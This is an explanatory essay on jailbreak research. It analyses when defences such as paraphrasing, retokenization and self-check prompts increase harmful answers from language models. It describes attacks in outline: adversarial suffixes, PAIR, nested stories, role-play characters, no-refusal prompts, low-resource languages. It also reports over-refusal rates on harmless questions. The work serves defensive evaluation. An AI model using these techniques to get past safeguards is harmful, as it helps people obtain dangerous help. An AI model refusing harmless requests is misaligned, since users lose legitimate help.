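# When safety interventions make language models easier to jailbreak

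## What it means for a defense to do harm

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the likely next piece. These models can write about almost anything their training material covers, including fraud, malware and weapons, so developers take measures to keep them from giving harmful answers. Any such measure is a defense, or safety intervention, whether it changes the model or something around it. Many defenses work, but some have raised the rate of harmful answers on some models, and others have lowered it on the requests researchers counted while it rose on others.

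### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection, then to follow instructions, and finally to refuse certain kinds of request. Developers teach it to refuse in safety training, where they adjust it using people's preferences between answers or feedback from another AI system. After that, the model usually refuses a direct harmful request (one made in plain words, with no trick added).

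A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get an answer that the model was trained to withhold. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define it in two steps. The attacker turns a harmful request into a different prompt, and the jailbreak succeeds if the model's reply to the new prompt fulfils the intent of the original request. The second step matters because a reply can answer the new prompt without helping with the harmful request.

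*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two explanations for why safety training leaves gaps. First, a model is trained to be helpful and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Second, safety training is much narrower than the general training before it, so a model may be able to handle a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form. Attacks based on these ideas succeeded on over 96% of the test prompts against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models in spring 2023. The best commercial models now resist attacks far better. In pilot runs reported in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), published attacks had almost no success against them.

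Both explanations give some reason to suspect that defenses can do harm too. A safety reminder adds another instruction to the prompt, and a reworded request may be less similar than the original to the requests used in safety training. Experiments are needed to show whether this makes a given model easier to jailbreak.

Defenses can act at several points. An input filter screens the user's message and can block it before it reaches the model, while a rewriting step passes on an altered version. Developers can also put safety rules in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Further training changes the model itself. Some methods steer the model while it produces the answer, and an output filter checks the text afterwards and can withhold or revise it.

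What can go wrong depends on where a defense acts. A filter that can only block may catch nothing or turn away harmless requests, but it cannot turn a refusal into a harmful answer, so it cannot increase the number of harmful answers in a given set. A defense that alters the prompt or the model may increase that number.

### Counting harmful answers

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, plain or disguised, that get a harmful answer:

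attack success rate = harmful requests that got a harmful answer ÷ harmful requests sent

Deciding which answers count as harmful requires a judge, which may be a list of words typical of refusals, a second language model, or a person.

The requests mostly come from benchmarks, which are fixed public lists. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, an early list of some 500 harmful instructions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviors, 200 of them ordinary text requests, and a standard procedure for scoring the answers. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. It is mainly used to count false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests.

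A defended model's rate of harmful answers means little unless it is compared with the same model's rate without the defense. Luo and Han gave 100 plain harmful requests to several models with no added defense, trying each request five times. Vicuna, a small open model from 2023, gave at least one harmful answer to 58 of the requests, and Llama 2 did so for 4. A rate of 10% with a defense would be an excellent result for Vicuna, but it would mean that Llama 2's rate had more than doubled.

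A test of a defense needs an undefended run with the same model, requests, judge and number of tries. The number of tries is easy to overlook. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a request with a 1% chance of success on one try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They argue that comparing a one-try rate with a many-try rate is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

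### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Take an imaginary model that gives harmful answers to 10 out of 100 harmful requests, and suppose that its developer adds a defense.

A defense may fail to help. For example, a developer adds a filter for banned words, and the same 100 requests still get 10 harmful answers. Very good test scores can conceal this kind of failure for a while. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) studied a toy version of the task by training three small models never to write the word "purple", partly on examples of attacks. All three then avoided the word on at least 99% of ordinary questions, and every time under attack prompts that were new to them. When the researchers searched for fresh attacks against the trained models, the models avoided the word at most 8.7% of the time. The training did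 make one model harder to attack, raising the search from 100 steps to 2,300, but it did not provide the near-perfect protection that the earlier scores suggested.

A defense backfires when the same model gives more harmful answers to the same requests with the defense than without it. For example, a safety reminder has backfired if 100 requests get 16 harmful answers with the reminder and fewer without it. A filter that stops 3% of attacks after its inventors promised 90% falls far short of the promise, but it has not backfired. The closest medical term is "iatrogenic effect", which means harm caused by the treatment itself.

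Displacement occurs when a defense reduces harm where researchers measure it but increases harm elsewhere. For example, after extra training in English, the number of harmful answers to 100 requests might fall from 10 to 4 in English but rise from 10 to 18 when the same requests are made in Swahili. Even with accurate measurements, a researcher who tested only in English would report a success, while one who tested only in Swahili would report a backfire.

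A defense can also reduce one kind of harm while increasing another. Röttger and colleagues tested a model from the French company Mistral with and without a protective system prompt. The prompt reduced unsafe answers, but the share of harmless questions that the model fully refused rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. People can also offset part or all of a defense's benefit by changing their behavior, which is called a compensating effect. For example, a developer who trusts a new filter may put less effort into training the model.

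In the last of the four outcomes only the measurement changes. The defense leads the model to refuse in new words, the judge's word list does not contain them, and the score goes from 10 to 16 although nobody has received any more harmful help. Chouldechova and colleagues show how large such an error can be. On average,

measured rate = (true rate × share of harmful answers that the judge catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags)

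In their example, two systems are equally safe, each with a true rate of harmful answers of 0.50, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. But the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge makes different mistakes on each system. It catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second system, the figures are 90% and 30%. If the first system were a model without a defense and the second were the same model with it, the defense would appear to backfire by 14 percentage points even though it had no effect on the true rate.

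Judge accuracy is a concern in defense research because a defense changes the style of the answers the judge reads. Luo and Han checked HarmBench's judge against their own labels and found that it agreed with them on 82% of answers from undefended models and 90% of answers from defended ones. They chose part of the sample for its doubtful cases, so the exact gap may not carry over to other tests. Mazeika and colleagues found that when judges only match words, the answer length a tester allows can also change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Anyone who reports that a defense backfired should therefore have read many of the answers or had people label them.

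### Percentage points and relative changes

A change in the success rate of jailbreaks can leave very different impressions depending on whether it is stated in percentage points or as a relative change. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes input and output filters for its model Claude that cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That is a fall of 81.6 percentage points, or about 95% in relative terms (81.6 divided by 86). When the starting rate is this high, both numbers sound impressive.

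When the rate of harmful answers is low, a small absolute increase can be a large relative one. If a defense raises the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 2% to 3%, the increase is one percentage point, or 50% in relative terms. The relative figure shows how strongly the defense affected the model. Calculating how many more people get a harmful answer requires the percentage-point increase and the number of requests.

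Luo and Han score a defense by its relative reduction, which is the fall in each attack's success rate divided by the undefended rate, averaged over all attacks. This is a sensible way to rank defenses, but it counts each attack equally, however rare it is in real use. The measure is also undefined for an attack that never succeeds without the defense, so the average could not include a rise from no harmful answers to a few.

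### Net change in harmful answers

To know whether a defense does more good than harm overall, one has to weight each change by how often that kind of request occurs:

net change = sum, over all kinds of request, of (share of traffic × change in attack success rate)

A negative result means fewer harmful answers. In a hypothetical case, a developer builds a defense against one particular jailbreak, which is used in 2% of harmful requests. The other 98% are direct requests.

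| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Rate without defense | Rate with defense | Contribution to net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 2% | 80% | 20% | −1.20 points |
| Direct harmful request | 98% | 3% | 5% | +1.96 points |
| All | 100% | 4.54% | 5.30% | +0.76 points |

Among 10,000 harmful requests, the defense prevents 120 harmful answers to jailbreaks but causes 196 more to plain requests, so the total rises from 454 to 530. On a benchmark made up only of that jailbreak, the rate of harmful answers would fall by 60 points. This fall is the defense's nominal benefit, the improvement on the attack or benchmark the developer built it for. Its net benefit, the improvement left after counting the harms it causes or moves elsewhere, is negative here.

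Whether the defense does more good than harm depends heavily on what share of harmful requests use the jailbreak. With these rates, the defense breaks even when that share is 2/62, or about 3.2%, and does more good than harm above it. Benchmarks can provide the rates, but only the operator of a service can measure the share, which will change as attackers give up on methods that no longer work.

The formula also treats every harmful answer as equally bad, although instructions for a weapon are worse than a rude joke. It leaves out false refusals, which need to be counted separately. Kim and colleagues point out that a system that always replies "I don't know" is perfectly safe but useless.

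Some defenses do make models harder to jailbreak, so none of this is a case against defenses in general. Luo and Han tried three combinations of filters, one of which also included a safety reminder, on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two small models from 2026. The combinations cut attack success by 85% to 100% in relative terms, but raised false refusals on XSTest from zero to between 1.2% and 8%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to Anthropic's filters that refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a single method that drew answers to all eight forbidden test questions with as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

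We therefore need to explain when a defense's net effect changes from helpful to harmful. The filters in these systems can only block, so they are unlikely to backfire. Measures that change the prompt are more likely to, and their average effects are much smaller. When Luo and Han tested four of them singly on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, the average relative reductions ranged from 2.1% to 18.1%. With an average reduction of 2% across five attacks and two models, some of the individual rates could easily have gone up.

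## Rewriting the prompt before the model sees it

Two simple defenses from 2023 lowered the rate of harmful answers in some cases and raised it in others. Both change the user's message before it reaches the model, to disrupt jailbreaks that depend on an exact string of characters. Zou and colleagues, who compiled AdvBench, had built a search that finds such strings. It makes many small changes to a run of text at the end of a harmful request and keeps the ones that make a refusal less likely. The resulting suffix looks like gibberish, but it often got the small open models of the time to comply. Because the search chooses each part of the suffix to work with the others, changing a few parts should stop it from working.

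### How paraphrasing and retokenization work

In paraphrasing, a second language model rewords the user's message, and the chat model receives only the new version. When a jailbreak adds gibberish to a harmful request, the second model usually keeps the meaning of the request and drops the gibberish, which has no meaning. The chat model then receives a plain harmful request, the kind its safety training covers best.

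Retokenization keeps every letter of the message but changes how it is divided into tokens, the common words or parts of words that a language model reads. Tokenizing software normally starts with very small pieces of text and merges them into longer ones by fixed rules. Retokenization skips some of these merges at random, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The model can still read ordinary text fairly well, probably because its training data contains plenty of misspelled and broken words. But the change should disrupt a jailbreak suffix tuned to one particular sequence of tokens.

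Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of both ideas in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They added suffixes to AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the prompts, the success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests without a suffix. On Guanaco, another small open model, it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for requests without a suffix.

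Paraphrasing did not make any of the failed attacks on Vicuna succeed. This is some evidence against a backfire, but only about a fifth of the attacks had failed, so there were few cases in which a backfire could have appeared. Jain and colleagues also did not report how paraphrasing affected plain requests.

Removing an adversarial suffix can only bring a model back to the rate at which it answers harmful requests without one. Alpaca, which had almost no safety training, answered 95% of those, and paraphrasing lowered its rate under attack only from 96% to 88%. Even that small drop came from the paraphraser, GPT-3.5, which sometimes refused to reword a harmful request, so Alpaca received an apology instead.

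The researchers did test retokenization on plain requests. The table shows their results with 40% of merges skipped, the setting that worked best against the suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco.

| Model | Suffix attack, no defense | Suffix attack, retokenized | Plain request, no defense | Plain request, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
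| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The defense weakened the attack on two models, but harmful answers to plain requests rose by 5 points on Vicuna and 2 on Guanaco. These changes are small, and the rate fell on Falcon. Still, Jain and colleagues noticed the rise and checked by hand that the answers were coherent. They suggested that refusal training had taught the models to refuse harmful requests in normal tokens but had not covered broken-up text, which fits Wei and colleagues' point about the narrowness of safety training. Jain and colleagues proposed including broken-up requests in the training as a remedy, but did not try it.

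### A larger rise on plain requests

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, found much bigger increases. They were presenting their own defense, which steers the first words of an answer towards a refusal, and used the two rewriting methods for comparison. They had little reason to tune these rival methods, and they skipped 20% of merges rather than the 40% that had worked best for Jain and colleagues. Their experiment is still unusually informative because it includes plain requests, an undefended run and two ways of scoring the answers.

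Each cell below gives the attack success rate, measured by refusal phrases, and then the average harm score GPT-4 gave the answers, rating every one from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). HEx-PHI is a list of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. The "nested story" attack wraps the request in layers of fiction.

| Model and requests | No defense | Paraphrasing | Retokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
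| Vicuna, plain AdvBench | 8% (1.34) | 14% (1.58) | 30% (1.58) |
| Vicuna, plain HEx-PHI | 17% (1.58) | 23% (1.71) | 33% (1.74) |
| Vicuna, suffix attack | 100% (4.70) | 20% (1.80) | 42% (1.58) |
| Llama 2, plain HEx-PHI | 2% (1.01) | 3% (1.02) | 15% (1.04) |
| Llama 2, nested story | 10% (1.18) | 8% (1.12) | 40% (1.16) |

When responses without refusal phrases were counted as successes, retokenization cut the suffix attack's success rate on Vicuna by more than half but nearly quadrupled the rate for plain AdvBench requests. Paraphrasing reduced the suffix attack's success rate further and raised the rate for plain requests less. On Llama 2, which already refused almost everything, retokenization quadrupled the success rate of the nested-story attack.

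Xu and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests to build the suffix attacks. They do not state how many plain AdvBench requests they sent, but the percentages are consistent with 50. If so, Vicuna gave 4 counted answers without a defense, 7 with paraphrasing and 15 with retokenization. The increase to 7 could easily be chance, but the increase to 15 probably is not. Both defenses also raised the rate on HEx-PHI, which is a larger sample, so there is fairly good evidence that they raise Vicuna's rate.

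### How much of the rise was harmful

Checking answers for refusal phrases does not distinguish harmful answers from confused ones. If a model misreads a broken-up request and writes about something else, its answer contains no apology and counts as a successful attack. A confused answer that does contain an apology counts as a safe refusal. When Jain and colleagues skipped 80% of merges, for example, Vicuna apologized and replied that it was not sure what the user was asking.

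The rise looks much smaller in the harm scores. On plain AdvBench requests, retokenization raised Vicuna's success rate by 22 percentage points but its average harm score by only 0.24. Suppose there were 50 requests, which would make the rise 11 extra answers. If all 11 had gone from harmless to extremely harmful, a rise of 4 points each, the average would have risen by 11 × 4 ÷ 50 = 0.88, nearly four times the actual increase. Most of the extra answers were therefore probably mild or irrelevant.

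Paraphrasing raised the harm score by 0.24, the same as retokenization, with only 3 extra answers. Three answers rising from a score of 1 to 5 would produce this increase (3 × 4 ÷ 50), though other combinations would too. Retokenization looks far worse than paraphrasing on plain requests when measured by refusal phrases, but the two are equal by harm score.

GPT-4's scores remove most of the evidence that retokenization backfired on Llama 2. With retokenization, the model's average score on HEx-PHI was 1.04. A harmless answer scores 1 and any other answer scores at least 2, so at most about 4 answers in 100 can have been rated as anything but harmless, yet 15 in 100 counted as successful attacks. Under the nested story, 40 in 100 counted as successes, but at most about 16 can have scored above 1, and the average score fell slightly. The most dramatic increase in the table therefore came mostly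 from a change in how the model worded harmless answers.

A smaller effect remains on Vicuna, where both measures rose on both lists of plain requests. GPT-4's harm scores also contain errors, but they are the better guide for this defense because garbled input is very likely to produce answers that are neither refusals nor harmful.

### The break-even share

Xu and colleagues' figures are enough to work out the break-even share for retokenization on Vicuna. Let s be the share of harmful requests that carry the suffix, and let all the others be plain. By refusal phrases, the defense takes 58 points off the rate for attacked requests and adds 22 points to the rate for plain ones:

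net change = −58 × s + 22 × (1 − s)

This is zero when s = 22 ÷ (22 + 58) = 27.5%. By harm score, retokenization lowers harm by 4.70 − 1.58 = 3.12 under attack and raises it by 0.24 on plain requests, so it breaks even at 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 3.12), or about 7%. Retokenization therefore hurts by both measures when s is below 7%, helps only by harm score between 7% and 27.5%, and helps by both above 27.5%. The plain HEx-PHI results give lower thresholds of 22% and 5%.

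The harm-score version assumes that a step from 1 to 2 matters as much as a step from 4 to 5, which is doubtful. It also doesn't account for who is asking. Someone who makes the effort to find a suffix may be more dangerous than someone who types a plain request, and an operator who thinks so should accept a lower break-even share.

These defenses were designed for the suffix attack. Xu and colleagues' results allow the same calculation for two attacks written in ordinary language. One is PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising the request until it works, and the other is the nested story.

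| Attack on Vicuna | Paraphrasing, refusal phrases | Paraphrasing, harm score | Retokenization, refusal phrases | Retokenization, harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 7% | 8% | 27.5% | 7% |
| PAIR | 9% | 8% | 65% | 21% |
| Nested story | never | 92% | never | 34% |

"Never" means that the attack succeeded every time with or without the defense, so the defense brought no gain there to offset the rise on plain requests. Paraphrasing works well against PAIR, perhaps because it disturbs the phrasing that made the prompt work. It does almost nothing against the nested story, whose plot stays the same when the wording changes. An operator who chose retokenization for its results against suffixes could easily end up less safe if attackers mostly wrote stories.

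Rewriting only the prompts that a filter flags as suspicious keeps much of the benefit and avoids most of the harm. Jain and colleagues tested a filter that flags text that is too unpredictable. It caught practically every suffix prompt and let every plain AdvBench request through. They concluded that rewriting makes most sense in combination with such a detector. Plain harmful requests then reach the model unchanged, and the model can refuse them as usual. The filter also flagged about one harmless prompt in ten, but rewriting those is a milder mistake than blocking them. Fluent attacks would get past the filter. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a similar filter cut the suffix attack's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to zero but did not change the rates for PAIR and the nested story.

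Selective rewriting would also limit the other drawbacks. In Xu and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing lowered Vicuna's score on a ten-point test of general helpfulness from 6.70 to 5.76 and roughly doubled the response time. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes answered a harmless question instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information.

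### Results on newer models

The most detailed later comparison is in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also presents a rival defense. The researchers ran eight attacks with 50 prompts each on four small models, and reported both a refusal-phrase rate and a harm score from GPT-4. The two newest models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, date from 2024. The figures below are averages over the eight attacks, calculated from the paper's results.

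| Model | No defense | Paraphrasing | Retokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11% (1.40) | 19% (1.02) | 23% (1.17) |
| Qwen2.5 | 51% (2.86) | 63% (2.44) | 46% (2.57) |
| Gemma 2 | 40% (2.36) | 44% (1.74) | 33% (2.16) |

Paraphrasing made all three models less likely to use refusal phrases, but it also lowered their harm scores. The nested story on Llama 2 gave nearly the same result as in Xu and colleagues' experiment: retokenization raised its success rate from 10% to 48%, while the harm score fell from 1.16 to 1.12.

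The phrase list can also miss much of the harm. Without any defense, AutoDAN, an attack that generates fluent jailbreak prompts by automated trial and error, succeeded only 18% of the time on Qwen2.5 according to the list. Yet its average harm score was 4.34, which is possible only if at least 83% of the answers scored above 1. One likely reason is that the list includes phrases such as "It's important to note", which also appear as disclaimers in answers that do help. Paraphrasing appeared to raise AutoDAN's success rate to 40%, but the harm score fell to 2.02. Two people checked 50 answers per model that had been classified as harmless using the list, and found no harmful ones. However, those answers were given with a defense in place, and nobody checked the answers that had counted as successes.

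Some of the increases hold up under this scrutiny. Across the 32 combinations of model (Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2), attack and rewriting method, the harm score fell in 18, stayed level in 4 and rose in 10. In 6 of those 10, the refusal-phrase rate also rose. The clearest case is an attack that tells the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal. On Gemma 2, paraphrasing raised its success rate from 14% to 66% and its harm score from 1.42 to 2.00. This rise is too large to dismiss, but some of the smaller ones are surely noise because each attack was tested on only 50 prompts.

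Rewriting did better in two other comparisons from 2025. In *SafeBehavior*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested paraphrasing and retokenization against five attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The attacks' success rate fell in 18 of 20 cases. In the other two, it rose from 34% to 43% with retokenization on Qwen2.5 and from 16% to 20% with paraphrasing on Mistral. Paraphrasing lowered the success rate of the nested-story attack on Qwen2.5 from 74% to 64%, whereas Gu and colleagues had found an increase from 84% to 98%. The same model, attack and type of defense can evidently give opposite results, depending on the prompts and the scoring. Retokenization also cut Qwen2.5's score on a short knowledge and reasoning test from 0.67 to 0.51, so newer models do not necessarily read broken-up text easily.

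Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, ran 19 attacks on Vicuna-7B. Every attack had a lower success rate with paraphrasing than without a defense, and the average fell from 51% to 27%. This is the strongest evidence against a general backfire under attack, but the defended and undefended results come from separate tables that may not have used the same judges, and the choice of judge alone could move the suffix attack's success rate from 0% to 95%.

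More recent defenses elaborate on the same idea. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a method that scrambles characters or words in the prompt, then repairs the text before the model reads it. In principle, the repair should help with plain requests, since the model no longer has to recognize a harmful request in broken text. Other systems reword the prompt several times and choose a response by a vote over the answers. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of models that accept images as well as text, points out that this in effect gives the attacker extra tries, because the defense sends five differently worded queries where an undefended model gets one. If most of the rewordings draw a harmful answer, the vote can return one even though the original wording would have failed.

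None of the three comparisons from 2025 measured plain requests, where Xu and colleagues had found the most robust rise in harmful answers. Their tests of rewriting also covered only small open models, so we don't know whether rewriting makes the leading models of 2026 give more harmful answers to plain requests.

Paraphrasing a jailbreak prompt might make it slightly more effective against some newer models. Luo and Han tested three well-known prompts that ask a model to play an unrestricted character. On GPT-4o, these prompts got no harmful answers to 100 requests within five tries, while 7 of the same requests got one when asked plainly. On Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the three prompts got harmful answers to 1 request, compared with 5 for plain requests. Luo and Han think developers have trained newer models to refuse these familiar characters. A paraphraser that removes the role-play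 instructions might therefore remove the text that triggers the refusal.

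## Asking the model to check its own answer, in ten languages

A developer can also leave the user's request unchanged and add an instruction telling the model to check its answer for safety. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested a self-verification prompt of this kind on six models in ten languages. Harmful answers became rarer in most comparisons but more common in others, and some of those increases are too large to be explained by chance.

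Language matters because developers have done most of their safety training in English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that harmful answers were about three times as likely in languages with little training text as in languages with a lot. Atil and colleagues used that paper's grouping for their ten languages. English, Spanish, German and Chinese are high-resource; Turkish, Arabic and Korean are medium-resource; and Bengali, Swahili and Telugu are low-resource.

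### The prompt and the tests

The system prompt describes the model as a cautious and helpful assistant that will check its response for safety after writing it. The user's question follows, with three steps. In step 1, the model writes its full response. In step 2, it reviews that response against three rules (no hate or harassment, no instructions for wrongdoing, no private or unsafe content) and labels it safe or unsafe without explanation. In step 3, it returns the response if the label was "safe" and otherwise redacts or revises the offending parts.

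The idea comes from Self-Guard, an earlier method that trained a model to label its own answers and used a simple filter to block the harmful ones. Atil and colleagues replaced the training with an instruction and removed the filter, so the model has to withhold what it has just written. The change matters because extra instructions, unlike a blocking filter, can add harmful answers.

The researchers sent 200 HarmBench requests and 520 AdvBench requests, first plainly and then using two jailbreaks. One, the logic jailbreak, restates the request as a formula in symbolic logic. The other, a no-refusal prompt that Atil and colleagues label Andrius25, forbids the usual ways of refusing and adds a string found by automated search.

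Atil and colleagues used a version tuned on GPT-4o for every model. GPT-4o also labeled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. Six models, ten languages, three forms of request and two benchmarks give 360 comparisons between the rate with the prompt and the rate without it.

### From percentages to counts

Atil and colleagues report the effect of the prompt as a relative improvement in the rate of unsafe answers, with a minus sign where the rate went up. Their baseline rates make it possible to recover the counts:

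unsafe answers with the prompt = unsafe answers without it × (1 − improvement ÷ 100)

Under the logic jailbreak in English, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 122 of 200 requests (61%) at baseline. The improvement was 67.2%, which leaves 122 × 0.328 = 40 unsafe answers. On plain English requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave 23 unsafe answers at baseline and the improvement was −139.1%, so the number rose to 23 × 2.391 = 55. The table shows the English HarmBench results as counts of unsafe answers out of 200 requests.

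| Model | Plain request | Logic jailbreak | No-refusal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 → 0 | 122 → 40 | 30 → 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23 → 55 | 160 → 134 | 198 → 195 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 → 16 | 119 → 120 | 199 → 188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 → 23 | 148 → 143 | 189 → 180 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27 → 13 | 133 → 107 | 95 → 169 |

The two biggest increases also appear on AdvBench. Qwen2.5-7B gave 48 unsafe answers to 520 plain requests, up from 3, and Llama-3.1-70B gave 416 under the no-refusal prompt, up from 281.

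The relative figures make the smaller rise look worse. The change from 3 to 48 appears in the paper as −1,500%, and the change from 95 to 169 as −77.9%. The first is a rise of about 9 percentage points and the second is 37.

Seven AdvBench comparisons have a small positive number in the improvement table even though their baseline is zero, which makes a relative change undefined. Each number matches a whole count of answers if it is read as a percentage of all 520 requests. For example, the 3.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 in German would be 19 answers. These seven entries are therefore probably small rises from zero, although they look like small improvements.

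### Where the prompt helped and where it hurt

Excluding those seven, unsafe answers fell in 300 comparisons, stayed level in 9 and rose in 44. The next table counts the rises. Each cell covers 20 comparisons, one for each language on each benchmark.

| Model | Plain request | Logic jailbreak | No-refusal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 1 | 1 |
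| Qwen2.5-14B | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 0 | 12 |

On Llama-3.1-70B, the self-check prompt improved results in all 40 comparisons that used plain requests or the logic jailbreak. A developer who tested only those would have missed the increases in unsafe answers under the no-refusal prompt, which occurred in some languages but not others. On HarmBench, unsafe answers under that prompt rose from 47 to 65 in German but fell from 47 to 33 in Spanish and from 154 to 91 in Chinese. AdvBench shows the same directions, so the differences are probably real, though it is hard to see why German and Spanish should differ.

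For Qwen2.5-7B, the split on plain requests runs roughly along the language groups.

| Languages | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource (4) | 113 → 194 of 800 | 15 → 123 of 2,080 |
| Medium-resource (3) | 124 → 90 of 600 | 57 → 81 of 1,560 |
| Low-resource (3) | 218 → 150 of 600 | 598 → 271 of 1,560 |

On this model, the prompt lowers the total when every language counts equally, from 455 to 434 on HarmBench and from 670 to 475 on AdvBench. But few services receive as many requests in Telugu as in English, and a service with mostly English-speaking users would give more harmful answers with the prompt than without it.

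### Do weaker models simply follow the instruction less well?

Atil and colleagues suggest that the prompt works better on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-70B because stronger models follow instructions better. They think Qwen2.5-7B may be unable to carry out the check. This fits the results for GPT-4o, which never got worse, and the smaller models' poor results on plain English requests.

It fits Llama-3.1-70B less well. That model can evidently follow the instruction, since it gave fewer unsafe answers to plain requests in every language on both benchmarks. Under the no-refusal prompt it had two sets of instructions, and a model that is better at following instructions could follow either set more closely. Step 1 of the check also calls for a full response, which pushes the model in the same direction as the attack. This would be a case of the conflict between helpfulness and safety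 that Wei and colleagues described, but this explanation is a guess. Testing it would require a version of the check prompt without step 1.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B across languages also fit the explanation poorly. With the check, unsafe answers to plain Swahili requests fell from 34 to 6 on HarmBench and from 188 to 22 on AdvBench, while those to plain English requests rose. If weakness were the problem, the check should have failed worst in Swahili, because the model answered 35% of questions correctly in Swahili on a translated test of general knowledge, compared with 72% in English. Knowledge and instruction-following are different skills, but a model that struggles with Swahili questions is unlikely to follow three-step instructions well in Swahili.

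Some of the improvement in low-resource languages may be spurious. Atil and colleagues left invalid answers out of the unsafe rate, so a harmful answer that turns into gibberish counts as an improvement. The results for the logic jailbreak in Telugu look suspicious for this reason. On HarmBench, unsafe answers fell to zero on three of the weaker models, from 38 on Qwen2.5-7B, 55 on Qwen2.5-14B and 80 on Llama-3.1-8B. On AdvBench, Qwen2.5-7B still gave 238 unsafe answers and Llama-3.1-8B gave 133, while the count for Qwen2.5-14B rose from 83 to 97. Unusable output on HarmBench seems a more likely explanation for the zeros than a real gain in safety.

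The small models do seem able to recognize harmful text. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) describes a probe that interrupts a model and compares how likely it is to continue with the word "harmful" or "harmless". In this test, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B sharply separated harmful text from harmless text. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) also found that versions of both models with their safety training removed were less harmful when instructed to reflect on safety before answering. The size of the improvement depended on how the researchers had removed the training.

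The order of the steps may matter more. The self-verification prompt tells the model to write a full response first, even to a plain harmful request that it would normally refuse. If the model complies, labels the text unsafe and then writes a safer version, the reply can still contain the harmful draft, because nothing in the prompt hides it. This would do the most damage where the model had been refusing reliably, as Qwen2.5-7B had in English.

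Self-reflection shows a roughly similar pattern in ordinary question answering. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examined it on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. On medium-difficulty questions, reflection tended to help when most of the model's first answers were wrong and often did harm when at least half were right. A check can improve less when there is little to correct. But a low starting rate cannot be the full explanation, since GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also had low starting rates on plain English HarmBench requests, and both rates fell to zero. Atil and colleagues found that the starting rate accounted for only 16% of the variation in absolute improvement across all the comparisons.

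### How much could be chance

If we treat the two sets of 200 answers as independent samples, the rise from 23 to 55 answers on Qwen2.5-7B is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 24 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, in German under the logic jailbreak, the rise from 5 to 15 answers is 5 points, with an interval of about 1 to 9 points. Taken alone, each rise would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

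But nobody picked these two comparisons in advance. If the prompt had no effect, a rise as large as the one from 5 to 15 would still occur by chance in one or two of every hundred comparisons, so we should expect several among 360.

One common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) applies it to 30 comparisons of how models respond to the same 300 requests in different forms. It also uses a paired test, which counts only the requests whose outcome changed and tests whether those changes favor one direction more than chance would explain. A rise in harmful answers from 91.00% to 98.67% on a Mistral model remained statistically significant after the correction.

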